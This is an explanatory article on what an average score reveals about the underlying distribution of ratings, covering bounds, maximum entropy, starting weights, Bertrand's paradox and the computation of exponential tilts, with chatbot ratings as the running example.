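# Probability distributions over outcomes when only an average score is known

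## What an average score leaves open

An average score is the mean of a numerical score over several results, and it is usually reported without the individual results. Many different distributions of results have the same mean, so the average alone is not enough to identify the distribution. Inferring the probabilities of the results from their average is an old problem. In statistical physics, physicists reason from the average energy of a system to the states of its particles. In the evaluation of AI systems, the problem arises with mean ratings from human judges, benchmark scores, and reward models, which developers train on human or machine judgements to score another model's outputs.

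Suppose that raters score a chatbot's response from 1 to 5, and we are told only that the average is 4. Every rater may have given it a 4, or three quarters may have given it a 5 and the rest a 1, since 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. We therefore can't tell from the average whether the raters agreed that the response was good or a quarter of them found it as bad as the scale allows.

### Distributions, spread and the compatible set

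An outcome here is a single rating from 1 to 5. A probability distribution gives each outcome a probability between 0 and 1, and the five probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a 1 is written p₁, that of a 2 is p₂, and so on. "All fours" is the distribution with p₄ = 1, and the split between 1s and 5s has p₁ = 0.25 and p₅ = 0.75. The expected value, or mean, is the sum of each score times its probability: p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. Both distributions have an expected value of 4.

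Distributions with the same average score can differ in spread, which is commonly measured by variance or entropy. Variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. For ratings from 1 to 5 with an average of 4, it is 0 if every rating is 4, and 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3 if a quarter of the ratings are 1 and the rest are 5. Entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the outcome probabilities p, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 bits for the first distribution and 0.81 bits for the second. The maximum for five outcomes is 2.32 bits, when every rating has probability 0.2, but that distribution has a mean of 3, so an average of 4 rules it out. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on the scores, so the two measures can disagree about which of two distributions is more spread out.

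The compatible set consists of all the distributions over the outcomes whose mean equals the known average. The requirement that the mean be 4 is the mean constraint. Five members of the set show how much room it leaves:

| Distribution of ratings | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Chance of a 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 3s, half 5s | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One third 2s, two thirds 5s | 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
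| One quarter 1s, three quarters 5s | 3 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 5% 1s, 10% 2s, 10% 3s, 30% 4s, 45% 5s | 1.4 | 1.92 | 0.75 |

Five probabilities that must add up to 1 leave four to choose freely, since the fifth is whatever remains. The mean constraint removes one more degree of freedom, which leaves three. The easiest way to see this is to count how far each rating falls short of 5. A 1 falls short by 4, a 2 by 3, a 3 by 2 and a 4 by 1, and an average rating of 4 means an average shortfall of 1:

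4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄ = 1

Any non-negative p₁, p₂ and p₃ for which 4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ is at most 1 give a compatible distribution. The equation then determines p₄, and p₅ is the remaining probability. The compatible distributions form a tetrahedron whose corners are the first four rows of the table, and every other compatible distribution is a weighted mixture of those four. For instance, the last row mixes them with weights of 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%, in order.

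MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a chapter of lecture notes by Paul Penfield (2003), works through a smaller case with the same structure. A restaurant sells a burger meal for $1, a chicken meal for $2 and a fish meal for $3, and an analyst knows only that customers pay $1.75 on average. Since the three probabilities must also sum to 1, there are two equations for three unknowns. The share of fish can be anywhere from 0 to 0.375, that of chicken from 0 to 0.75 and that of burgers from 0.25 to 0.625. Some customers must have bought burgers because the average is below the price of chicken. Similarly, if the average rating is 4.2, at least a fifth of the ratings must be 5s. An average of exactly 4 does not require any particular rating to occur.

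### What the average settles

No term in the shortfall equation can be negative, so 4p₁ cannot exceed 1, and the probability of a 1 lies between 0 and 0.25. For the same reason, p₂ is at most one third and p₃ is at most one half. The combined probability of 1, 2 and 3 is also at most one half, because each of those ratings is at least 2 points below 5. At least half of the ratings are therefore 4s or 5s.

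These limits are instances of Markov's inequality. If a score cannot fall below zero, then for any positive number a, the probability of a score of at least a is at most the mean divided by a. This holds because outcomes with scores of a or more contribute at least a times their total probability to the mean, and no other outcome contributes a negative amount to offset them. The shortfall has a mean of 1, so the probability of a shortfall of 4, which is a rating of 1, is at most 1/4. Applied directly to the ratings, the inequality gives a probability of at most 4/5 for a 5. This bound is looser than necessary because ratings start at 1, not 0. Subtracting 1 from every rating first lowers the bound to 3/4, which the split between 1s and 5s attains.

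The distributions that fit a given average depend on both the lowest and the highest possible score. A count of mistakes cannot go below zero but may have no upper limit. If a student averages 4 mistakes per test, the chance of 10 or more is at most 0.4, but the chance of a perfect test can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the rare bad test has enough mistakes.

The variance has limits too. The rating X lies between 1 and 5, so the product (5 − X)(X − 1) is never negative, and neither is its expected value. With a mean of 4, multiplying out gives 6 × 4 − 5 − E[X²] ≥ 0, so E[X²], the expected square of the rating, is at most 19. The variance is E[X²] minus the square of the mean, so it is at most 19 − 16 = 3. In general, scores between m and M with mean μ have a variance of at most (M − μ)(μ − m), and only a distribution with all its probability at m and M reaches that maximum. The smallest variance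 at an average of 4 is 0, because 4 is itself a rating. When the average falls between two neighbouring ratings, the variance is smallest if all the probability is on those two. For an average of 4.5, that means half 4s and half 5s, with a variance of 0.25.

This last result does not always hold for entropy. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, state that, at any given mean on a five-point scale of agreement, entropy is lowest when only the two nearest points have any probability. That is correct when the mean is a whole number, but not at some means in between. At a mean of 4.5, half 4s and half 5s have an entropy of 1 bit, while one eighth 1s and seven eighths 5s have only 0.54 bits.

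### When the average is enough for a decision

The distribution behind an average doesn't matter when the payoff from a response is linear in its rating. If the payoff is a + b × rating and the average rating is 4, the expected payoff is a + 4b for every distribution with that average. A company that pays a contractor $10 per rating point should expect to pay $40, whether or not the raters agreed. Between two responses with this kind of payoff, the one with the higher average is better.

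In the example, only linear payoffs have the same expected value throughout the compatible set. Suppose a payoff u has this property. Comparing all 4s with the half-and-half mixture of 3s and 5s gives u(4) = ½u(3) + ½u(5), and the other two corners give u(4) = ⅓u(2) + ⅔u(5) and u(4) = ¼u(1) + ¾u(5). Together, these equations put the five payoffs on a straight line. The average therefore doesn't determine the expected value of any nonlinear payoff.

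An average score constrains some quantities more than others. Suppose ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and average 4. If a team releases a response only when the next rater gives it at least a 4, the chance of release can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The 10th percentile, the level at or below which the lowest tenth of ratings lies, is 4 if all the ratings are 4s, but 1 if a quarter are 1s and the rest are 5s. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall from 5, its expected value is the variance plus 1, which is between 1 and 4.

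The information missing from an average score matters most for tail risks. Suppose a rating of 1 means that a response harms the user at a cost of $1,000. With an average of 4, the expected cost per response is between $0 and $250. That range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a safeguard would prevent the harm but costs $300 per response, someone who cares only about expected cost should refuse it whatever the distribution. If it costs $100, the decision depends on whether p₁ is above or below 0.1, which the average doesn't determine.

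### Three things that people call "the average"

The mean constraint treats 4 as the exact mean of the distribution, which rules out every distribution with a different mean. But "the average" can also refer to the mean of a finite sample or to a mean predicted by a model. A sample mean is evidence about the distribution, and a larger sample gives stronger evidence. Someone using a predicted mean should look for the distribution the model derived it from, if there is one, and otherwise allow for the model's error.

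A stated expectation is the clearest case, for example when the designer of a simulation has fixed the expected rating at 4, but even then the number may be of little use. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, a tutorial on maximum-entropy methods, distinguishes means that are relevant to the problem from means used only because their values happen to be known. He argues that inferences from the second kind are the best available under the circumstances but are not guaranteed to be good. A mean rating is often of the second kind, since evaluators tend to report the mean out of habit.

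Most reported averages are means of finite samples, which restrict the ratings in the sample exactly but the next rating only loosely. If three ratings on a five-point scale average 4, none of them can be a 1, since two 5s and a 1 add up to only 11 of the required 12, but a fourth rater could still give a 1. This distinction fades in very large samples, because the sample mean is very probably close to the expected value. For a model in which the mean is known to be the relevant quantity, Caticha shows that the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of observations, and that with few observations the prior (the probabilities held before the data came in) can shift the answer noticeably. *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference* therefore uses Bayes' theorem for sample averages and the method of maximum entropy for expected values.

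In practice, users of maximum entropy normally start from empirical data and simply set the expected value equal to the sample average, as Uffink (1996) observes in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*. He finds the standard argument for doing so unsatisfactory, and other rules for turning data into constraints are possible.

When a model predicts a mean score, the full distribution behind it may also be available. Brockers and colleagues asked six language models how much they agreed with various statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and computed both the mean and the entropy from the probabilities that each model gave to the five answers. For Llama, Qwen and DolphinMixtral, a neutral mean came mostly from probability spread over several answers, while Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok concentrated their probability on the neutral answer itself. When pairs of agents running on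 the same model then discussed a topic, higher entropy tended to go with more variable shifts of opinion, though the correlation ranged from 0.38 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. A reward model that returns a single number does not provide such a distribution.

### Ways to proceed from the average alone

Someone who knows only the average may still have to estimate the probability of a 1. One option is to choose the compatible distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, defended this choice as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The restaurant example in the MIT notes shows its appeal. If customers paid $2 on average, an analyst could assume that everybody bought chicken (0 bits of entropy) or that half bought burgers and half bought fish (1 bit), but either assumption goes beyond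 what the analyst knows. A sceptic can reply that the highest-entropy distribution is also just one of the compatible distributions, and that choosing it needs its own justification.

Another response is to update a prior. A passage in *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* describes starting with probabilities for whole sequences of results, discarding every sequence whose average differs from the known one, and working out the probability of the next result from the sequences that remain. The passage presents this as very different from maximising entropy under a constraint. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) instead treats maximum entropy as the special case of Bayesian inference in which the prior favours high-entropy distributions. According to Uffink, whether the two methods conflict at all depends heavily on the rule that turns data into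 constraints.

An evaluator can also keep every distribution compatible with the average instead of choosing one. They can then report that the chance of a 1 lies between 0 and 0.25, and look for a decision that is acceptable across that range, for instance by comparing worst cases.

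## Choosing the outcomes and their starting weights

Before using an average, an analyst must list the possible outcomes and give each one a starting weight, which is its probability before the average is taken into account. Statisticians also call these weights the base measure or reference distribution. For ratings from 1 to 5, the obvious choice is to give each of the five ratings a weight of 0.2. If the average is 4, the maximum-entropy distribution then gives a rating of 1 a probability of about 0.048. Other defensible lists and weights give it a probability as low as 0.004 or as high as 0.116, so the analyst needs to justify the choice.

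### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Laplace relied on it in 1814 when he defined an event's probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case. Keynes restated the principle in 1921 and gave it its current name. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2019) explains that the principle gave these writers a way to find out what the probabilities are. The mathematics of probability alone doesn't establish that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads.

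The principle works best when the outcomes have a known physical symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a six-faced die. Swapping the faces changes nothing essential, so it seems natural to give them equal probabilities. Someone who has examined the die has a reason to treat the faces alike.

Ratings have no such symmetry. Swapping 1 and 5 turns a terrible response into an excellent one. An analyst who knows nothing about the raters has no reason to expect 5s to be more common than 1s, or equally common. At most, someone who doesn't know which end of the scale is good could require the weights to stay the same when the scale is reversed. Then 1 and 5 must have equal weights, as must 2 and 4, but the weights could be 0.2 for every rating or 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes a similar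 case involving a rod, where the principle of indifference requires only that the distribution be symmetric under reflection. On this view, the principle narrows down the distributions but doesn't always leave just one.

Keynes also saw that the principle depends on how we divide up the alternatives. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, we might give "red" a probability of 1/2 because the book is either red or not red. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 to "black" and to "blue", and three mutually exclusive colours cannot all have a probability of 1/2. In a version mentioned by Shackel and Rowbottom, the probability that a book is colourful is 1/2 if the alternatives are "colourful" and "not colourful", but 7/9 if the alternatives are seven colours plus black and white.

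Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle of indifference only to alternatives that cannot be divided into further alternatives of the same kind. This only partly solves the problem, because the analyst must still choose how to describe the outcomes. A rating of 5 is indivisible if the outcomes are the buttons on a form, but it can be divided if they are the judgements behind the buttons, such as "accurate" and "accurate and well written".

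### Why the list matters even when the average is known

Knowing the average doesn't always correct a poor choice of outcomes. Suppose a die has an expected roll of 55/14, or about 3.93. If the outcomes are the six faces, the maximum-entropy probabilities for faces 1 to 6 are 0.111, 0.129, 0.150, 0.174, 0.202 and 0.234.

Now divide the faces into fourteen finer outcomes: one for face 1, two for face 2, three for face 3, two for face 4, and three each for faces 5 and 6. With equal weights of 1/14, the expected roll is

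(1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 + 3×5 + 3×6) / 14 = 55/14.

Equal weights on the fourteen outcomes already satisfy the mean constraint, and no other distribution over them has a higher entropy. The maximum-entropy probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are therefore 0.071, 0.143, 0.214, 0.143, 0.214 and 0.214. A 3 is now more likely than a 4, although the die and its average have not changed.

The same is true of the running example. With five equally weighted ratings and an average of 4, the maximum-entropy method makes each rating about 1.76 times as probable as the one below it. The probabilities, from 1 to 5, are 0.048, 0.084, 0.148, 0.261 and 0.459. If the form instead has two top options, "very good" and "perfect", that both count as a 5, there are six equally weighted outcomes. With the same average, the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are then 0.067, 0.094, 0.132, 0.186 and 0.521, where the last figure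 is the total for both top options.

An extra way to get a 5 makes a 1 more likely. The extra option pulls the mean up, so high ratings must be favoured less strongly to keep the mean at 4. Each outcome is now only 1.40 times as probable as one that scores a point less, which leaves more probability at the bottom of the scale. Splitting the 4 instead makes a 1 less likely. Because a 4 equals the required mean, the ratio stays at 1.76, but the extra 4 lowers the probability of every other rating, and the chance of a 1 falls to 0.038.

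By splitting outcomes in the right proportions, an analyst can get any compatible distribution in which every rating has a positive, rational probability. For example, the analyst could split the five ratings into twenty equally weighted outcomes: one that scores 1, two that score 2, two that score 3, six that score 4 and nine that score 5. Their mean is 4, so the maximum-entropy distribution is 5% 1s, 10% 2s, 10% 3s, 30% 4s and 45% 5s. The claim that maximum entropy adds no unwarranted assumptions therefore depends on the list of outcomes. In contrast, the limits of 0 and 0.25 on the chance of a 1 are the same however finely we divide the ratings.

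A finer list of outcomes can arise naturally. Suppose a grader checks a response against four criteria and awards 1 point plus 1 for each criterion met. There are sixteen patterns of passes and failures. One pattern gives a 1, four give a 2, six give a 3, four give a 4 and one gives a 5. If the sixteen patterns have equal weights and the average rating is 4, the maximum-entropy distribution treats the criteria as independent, each with a 3/4 chance of being met. The chance of a 1 is then (1/4)⁴, or about 0.004, which is about a twelfth of what it would be if the same grading form were described by five equally weighted ratings.

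### Continuous scores

A continuous score has no finite list of outcomes to count. Suppose a score x can take any value from 0 to 1. If we spread the probability evenly over x, the chance of a score below 0.5 is 0.5. If we spread it evenly over x³, the chance is 0.125, because x is below 0.5 exactly when x³ is below 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about x knows nothing about x³ either, so the principle of indifference supports both answers.

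The starting weights still matter when the average is known. Suppose the average of x is 0.5. If the starting weights are spread evenly over x, the maximum-entropy distribution stays even and puts 10% of the probability on scores below 0.1. If they are spread evenly over x³, it puts only about 1.7% there, so the choice between x and x³ changes the estimated risk of a very low score by a factor of about six.

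The best-known problem of this kind is Bertrand's paradox, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three answers, depending on what we spread evenly:

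- If we fix one end of the chord and spread its angle evenly, the answer is 1/3, because a third of the angles give a long chord.
- If we spread the distance from the centre of the circle to the chord evenly, the answer is 1/2, because a chord is long when it passes within half a radius of the centre.
- If we spread the midpoint of the chord evenly over the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoints of long chords fill a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

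The answers 1/2 and 1/4 differ much as the answers for x and x³ do, because an even spread over area is an even spread over the square of the distance. *The Principles of Probability* proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference.

### Jaynes's defence and the replies

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, accepted that it is dangerous to treat events as equally likely just because we see no difference between them, since having no reason to prefer one is "not enough to make them occur equally often". But he thought that physicists and card players had used indifference too successfully to abandon it, and he proposed applying it to whole problems. If two problems look exactly the same to the people solving them, those people should assign the same probabilities, and this requirement can determine the answer. In poker, for instance, the order of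 the deck before shuffling is unspecified, so the chance of a hand must not depend on that order, and it won't if the dealer shuffles properly.

Bertrand's question doesn't specify the size or position of the circle. Jaynes therefore required that the distribution of chords stay the same when someone slightly resizes or moves the circle. Resizing rules out the answer of 1/3 but not 1/2 or 1/4, and moving the circle leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler then stood and tossed broom straws onto a 5-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes argued that any other result would have required great skill, because the thrower would have had to produce different distributions on neighbouring circles.

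Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the symmetries have no fixed meaning until we specify how to select the chords. A long straw that lands across two overlapping circles makes a chord in each, and Jaynes's condition relates the midpoints of those two chords. With other ways of selecting chords, the same symmetries give different equations. Drory claims that invariance under rotation, resizing and moving can yield any of Bertrand's three answers, and he reports an experiment that supports an answer other than Jaynes's. The broom-straw experiment therefore confirms a prediction about thrown straws, but it doesn't show that 1/2 is the only reasonable answer to Bertrand's question.

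*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference, provided the problem is unambiguous and we apply the principle where the randomisation actually occurs. This is sensible advice for ratings, but it doesn't lead to equal weights. If an evaluator picks a rater at random from a pool, each rater has the same chance of selection. The chance of a 5 is then the share of raters in the pool who would give a 5, which need not be 0.2.

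According to Shackel and Rowbottom, specifying how to choose the chord evades Bertrand's question, which was about chords in general. They also argue that maximum entropy can't answer it without such a specification. The entropy of a continuous distribution has no upper limit, so infinitely many distributions over chords tie for the highest. For any of these that gives a long chord a probability above 1/2, another gives it a probability below 1/2, so the only probability they could all give is 1/2. But the same reasoning gives a probability of 1/2 each to chords shorter than half the triangle's side and to chords between half the side and the full side. Together these are all the chords that are not long, so their total probability would be 1 instead of 1/2.

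This argument doesn't apply to a fixed list of five ratings, where exactly one compatible distribution has the highest entropy. The difficulty there is choosing the list. Jaynes conceded that his method didn't solve every problem of this type. In his example, a mixture of water and wine is known to be at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Spreading probability evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, but spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. He suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

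### Relative entropy to stated weights

We can stop the answer from changing with the list of outcomes if we state the starting weights and keep them consistent from one list to another. Let q be the starting weights and p the distribution we want. We minimise the relative entropy, the sum of p log(p/q), which measures how far p departs from q, instead of maximising the entropy of p. For n equally weighted outcomes, relative entropy equals log n minus entropy, so the two methods give the same answer, and maximising entropy implicitly assumes equal starting weights.

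Suppose we give each rating a weight of 0.2 and then split the 5 into "very good" and "perfect". The two versions must share the original 0.2, for instance as 0.1 each. With those weights, minimising relative entropy gives a 1 the same probability as before the split, 0.048, and each version of the 5 about 0.23.

This works because of how relative entropy behaves when we split an outcome. Say that outcome k has probability pₖ, and that its parts receive shares aⱼ of pₖ and shares bⱼ of the starting weight qₖ. The contribution of outcome k to the relative entropy becomes

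pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) + pₖ Σ aⱼ log(aⱼ/bⱼ).

The first term is the contribution before the split. The second is never negative, and it is zero when the parts divide the probability in the same proportions as the starting weight. Dividing it that way is therefore best, and it leaves every rating's total probability unchanged. For a continuous score, changing from x to x³ multiplies the densities p and q by the same factor at each point, so the ratio p/q stays the same and the answer doesn't change.

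The disadvantage is that someone has to supply q. The formula doesn't determine whether "very good" and "perfect" should share the weight of a single rating or have a full weight each. Shackel and Rowbottom make the related point, about chords, that minimising relative entropy only finds the distribution nearest to a prior, so it doesn't help someone who has no prior. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) presented maximum entropy as a step towards removing the arbitrariness from prior probabilities. With relative entropy, some arbitrariness remains, but it is visible because the analyst has to write down the starting weights.

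### Where the weights can come from

The table shows how much the starting weights matter when the average rating is 4. The past ratings in the last row are invented for illustration.

| Source of the weights | Starting weights for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal ratings | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.048 | 0.459 |
| Six equal options, two of which count as a 5 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.521 |
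| Sixteen equal patterns of four criteria | 1/16, 1/4, 3/8, 1/4, 1/16 | 0.004 | 0.316 |
| Past ratings of similar responses | 0.20, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.116 | 0.504 |

Past frequencies, when available, are the most direct source of starting weights. In the last row, the same raters gave earlier responses a 1 fairly often, so a 1 keeps a relatively high probability for the new response even after the method raises the mean from 3.6 to 4. This could change a decision about the $100 safeguard against $1,000 of harm in the earlier example. The expected harm per response is about $48 with five equal weights and $116 with the past ratings, so only the past ratings justify the safeguard. Past frequencies can mislead when the earlier responses were of a different kind. They can also wrongly rule out a rating that has never occurred, because an outcome with a starting weight of zero keeps a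 probability of zero whatever the average is. An analyst who thinks a 1 is possible should therefore give it some weight even if the records contain none.

When there are no records, a generative model, which describes how the scores come about, can supply the weights. The sixteen patterns come from such a model, in which a response meets each criterion independently with probability 1/2. Independence is a strong assumption. If the criteria always succeeded or failed together, the only possible ratings would be 1 and 5, and an average of 4 would make the chance of a 1 exactly 0.25. Anyone using such a model should check how often responses fail several criteria at once.

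Transformation invariance, the method Jaynes used for the chords, can supply weights for some continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 cm. The chance that the side is under 2 cm is 1/3 if we spread the probability evenly over length, but 1/5 if we spread it evenly over area. Jeffreys and Jaynes instead required that the choice of unit make no difference. If we measure in units of 2 cm, the ranges from 1 to 2 cm and from 2 to 4 cm become ½ to 1 and 1 to 2. Taking reciprocals swaps these ranges. If using the reciprocal also makes no essential difference, as when we describe a repeating event by its frequency instead of its period, each range should have probability 1/2. The same argument applied to area gives the same answer.

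This argument applies only to a quantity with a true zero and an arbitrary unit, such as length or response time. A rating from 1 to 5 has neither, because its lowest value is a label the form's designer chose, and doubling every rating would produce numbers that aren't on the form.

Trust in whoever reports the average can also justify equal starting weights. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) argues that a person who maximises entropy is charitably assuming that an informant has left out nothing relevant. On this reading, someone who hears only "the average was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5" may keep the weights equal because a careful evaluator would have mentioned a cluster of 1s. This justification is weaker if the evaluator reports carelessly, and it fails if the evaluator never looked at the individual ratings.

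## Computing the maximum-entropy distribution

Once an analyst has chosen the outcomes and their starting weights, finding the maximum-entropy distribution requires computing only one number, lambda (λ). The analyst multiplies each starting weight by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. A positive λ favours high scores, a negative λ favours low ones, and λ = 0 leaves the starting weights unchanged. For five equally weighted ratings with a mean of 4, λ is about 0.566, which gives the earlier ratio of e^0.566 ≈ 1.76 between neighbouring ratings.

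### Why the solution is a tilt

The ratio between neighbouring probabilities is constant because otherwise a small shift of probability could raise the entropy. Moving a tiny probability 2ε from a rating of 4, with ε going to 3 and ε to 5, keeps the total and the mean the same and changes the entropy by about ε(2 log p₄ − log p₃ − log p₅). If that change is positive, the move raises the entropy, and if it is negative, the opposite move does. At the maximum it must therefore be zero, so p₅/p₄ = p₄/p₃. The same holds for any three neighbouring ratings, so the ratio is constant along the whole scale.

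Lagrange multipliers extend this argument to any scores and starting weights. Let outcome i have score sᵢ and starting weight qᵢ, and let μ be the known mean. We want to minimise the relative entropy Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), or equivalently to maximise its negative, while keeping the total at 1 and the mean at μ. We add each condition to the objective with its own multiplier, using natural logarithms:

L = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ sᵢpᵢ − μ)

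Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

−log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − 1 + α + λsᵢ = 0,

and therefore

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λsᵢ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ qⱼ exp(λsⱼ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists call Z the partition function and use the same formula for the states of a system with a known average energy. Some papers, including *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025), use exp(−λs) instead, which reverses the sign of λ but doesn't change the probabilities.

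A zero derivative alone doesn't prove that the tilt is the best solution. To check, write p* for the tilt and D(p‖q) for the relative entropy of p to q. The logarithm of p*ᵢ/qᵢ is λsᵢ − log Z, which is linear in the score, so its expected value is the same under every compatible distribution. It follows that, for any compatible p,

D(p‖q) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖q).

The term D(p‖p*) is zero if p equals p* and positive otherwise, so every other compatible distribution is further from the starting weights than the tilt is. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, derive uniqueness from the strict concavity of entropy. If two compatible distributions tied for the highest entropy, an even mixture of them would also be compatible and have higher entropy than either.

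### Finding lambda

The mean of the tilted distribution is the derivative of log Z with respect to λ, and the derivative of that mean is the distribution's variance. The variance is positive as long as at least two different scores have some probability, so the mean always increases with λ, from near the lowest score when λ is very negative to near the highest when λ is very large. Every mean strictly between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to exactly one λ.

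In the running example, write r for e^λ, the ratio between neighbouring ratings. The mean is 4 when the deviations from 4, weighted by r, r², r³, r⁴ and r⁵, add up to zero:

−3r − 2r² − r³ + r⁵ = 0, or r⁴ = r² + 2r + 3.

The only positive solution is r ≈ 1.761. Most problems don't reduce to such a short equation, but since the mean always rises with λ, a simple search works. At λ = 0 the mean is 3, which is too low, and at λ = 1 it is 4.45, which is too high. The midpoint, 0.5, gives 3.91, so λ must be between 0.5 and 1, and each further halving of the interval doubles the precision. Newton's method is faster. It divides the difference between the target mean and the current mean by the current variance, then adds the result to λ. Starting from 0, it goes to 0.5, then 0.5637, then 0.5661.

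| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight | 1 | 1.761 | 3.102 | 5.465 | 9.625 | 20.954 |
| Probability | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.261 | 0.459 | 1 |
| Rating × probability | 0.048 | 0.168 | 0.444 | 1.043 | 2.297 | 4 |

This distribution has an entropy of 1.94 bits, a variance of 1.37, and a 0.72 probability of a 4 or 5.

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Jaynes's 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, not the 3.5 we would expect from a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, a teaching notebook, finds λ ≈ 0.371 in ten iterations of a standard root-finding routine. The probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165,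 0.240 and 0.347, each about 1.45 times the one before.

### Adding other information

With equal starting weights, a known mean always produces probabilities that rise or fall steadily along the scale, or are all equal. The result can't have a peak in the middle or a cluster at each end. A known variance makes those shapes possible by adding a quadratic term, so that pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ exp(λsᵢ + νsᵢ²), where ν (nu) is a second number to solve for. The effect on the running example is large:

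| What is known | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, variance 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Mean 4 only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Mean 4, variance 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

When the variance is 2, ν is positive and a score of 1 becomes more likely than a 2 or a 3. Readers can therefore learn a lot about how many people hated the response if the evaluator reports the standard deviation along with the mean.

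Checking that a solution exists is worthwhile when both the mean and the variance are specified, because the two can be incompatible. Predictive Science Lab sets an exercise in which readers add a variance constraint of 0.2 to the die with a mean of 4.5, and warns that it could take several hours. The exercise has no solution, because whole-number scores with a mean of 4.5 have a variance of at least 0.25.

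The known information can also include a limit on a probability. Oikonomou and Grünwald add to the same die the condition that 1s and 2s together make up at most 10% of tosses. Their share would be 13% without this cap, so a 20% cap would have no effect, but the 10% cap changes the probabilities of faces 1 to 6 to 0.043, 0.057, 0.145, 0.189, 0.246 and 0.321. The ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring faces is still constant within each group, 1 to 2 and 3 to 6, but is now about 1.30.

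If a score can take any value from 0 upwards and the starting weights are even, a known mean μ gives the exponential distribution, with density (1/μ) exp(−x/μ). For example, if a model takes 4 minutes on average to finish a task, the chance that it takes more than 10 minutes is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08 under this distribution. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 0.4. For whole-number counts, the result is the geometric distribution. The student who averages 4 mistakes per test would have a 0.2 chance of a perfect test and about a 0.11 chance of 10 or more mistakes. When the score has no upper limit, a solution may not exist for some starting weights, because a heavy enough tail makes Z infinite for every positive λ.

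A mean of 5, the top of the scale, requires a probability of 1 on 5, and no finite λ produces that distribution. The ratio of each rating's probability to that of the rating below it is about 11 at a mean of 4.9 and about 101 at 4.99, and it grows without limit as the mean approaches 5. An analyst who sets the expected rating equal to the sample average will conclude from three 5s that a fourth rater is certain to give a 5. This absurd conclusion comes from treating a small sample's average as an exact expected value.

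### The argument from counting sequences

So far, we have seen how to find the distribution with the highest entropy, but not why anyone should believe it. Jaynes, in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979), offered a reason that doesn't rely on entropy as a measure of ignorance. Suppose 20 raters give an average of 4, and call a list of who gave which rating a sequence. Some sets of ratings can arise in far more ways than others:

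| Ratings given by 20 raters | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| Twenty 4s | 1 |
| Five 1s and fifteen 5s | 15,504 |
| Ten 3s and ten 5s | 184,756 |
| One 1, two 2s, two 3s, six 4s and nine 5s | About 2.3 billion |

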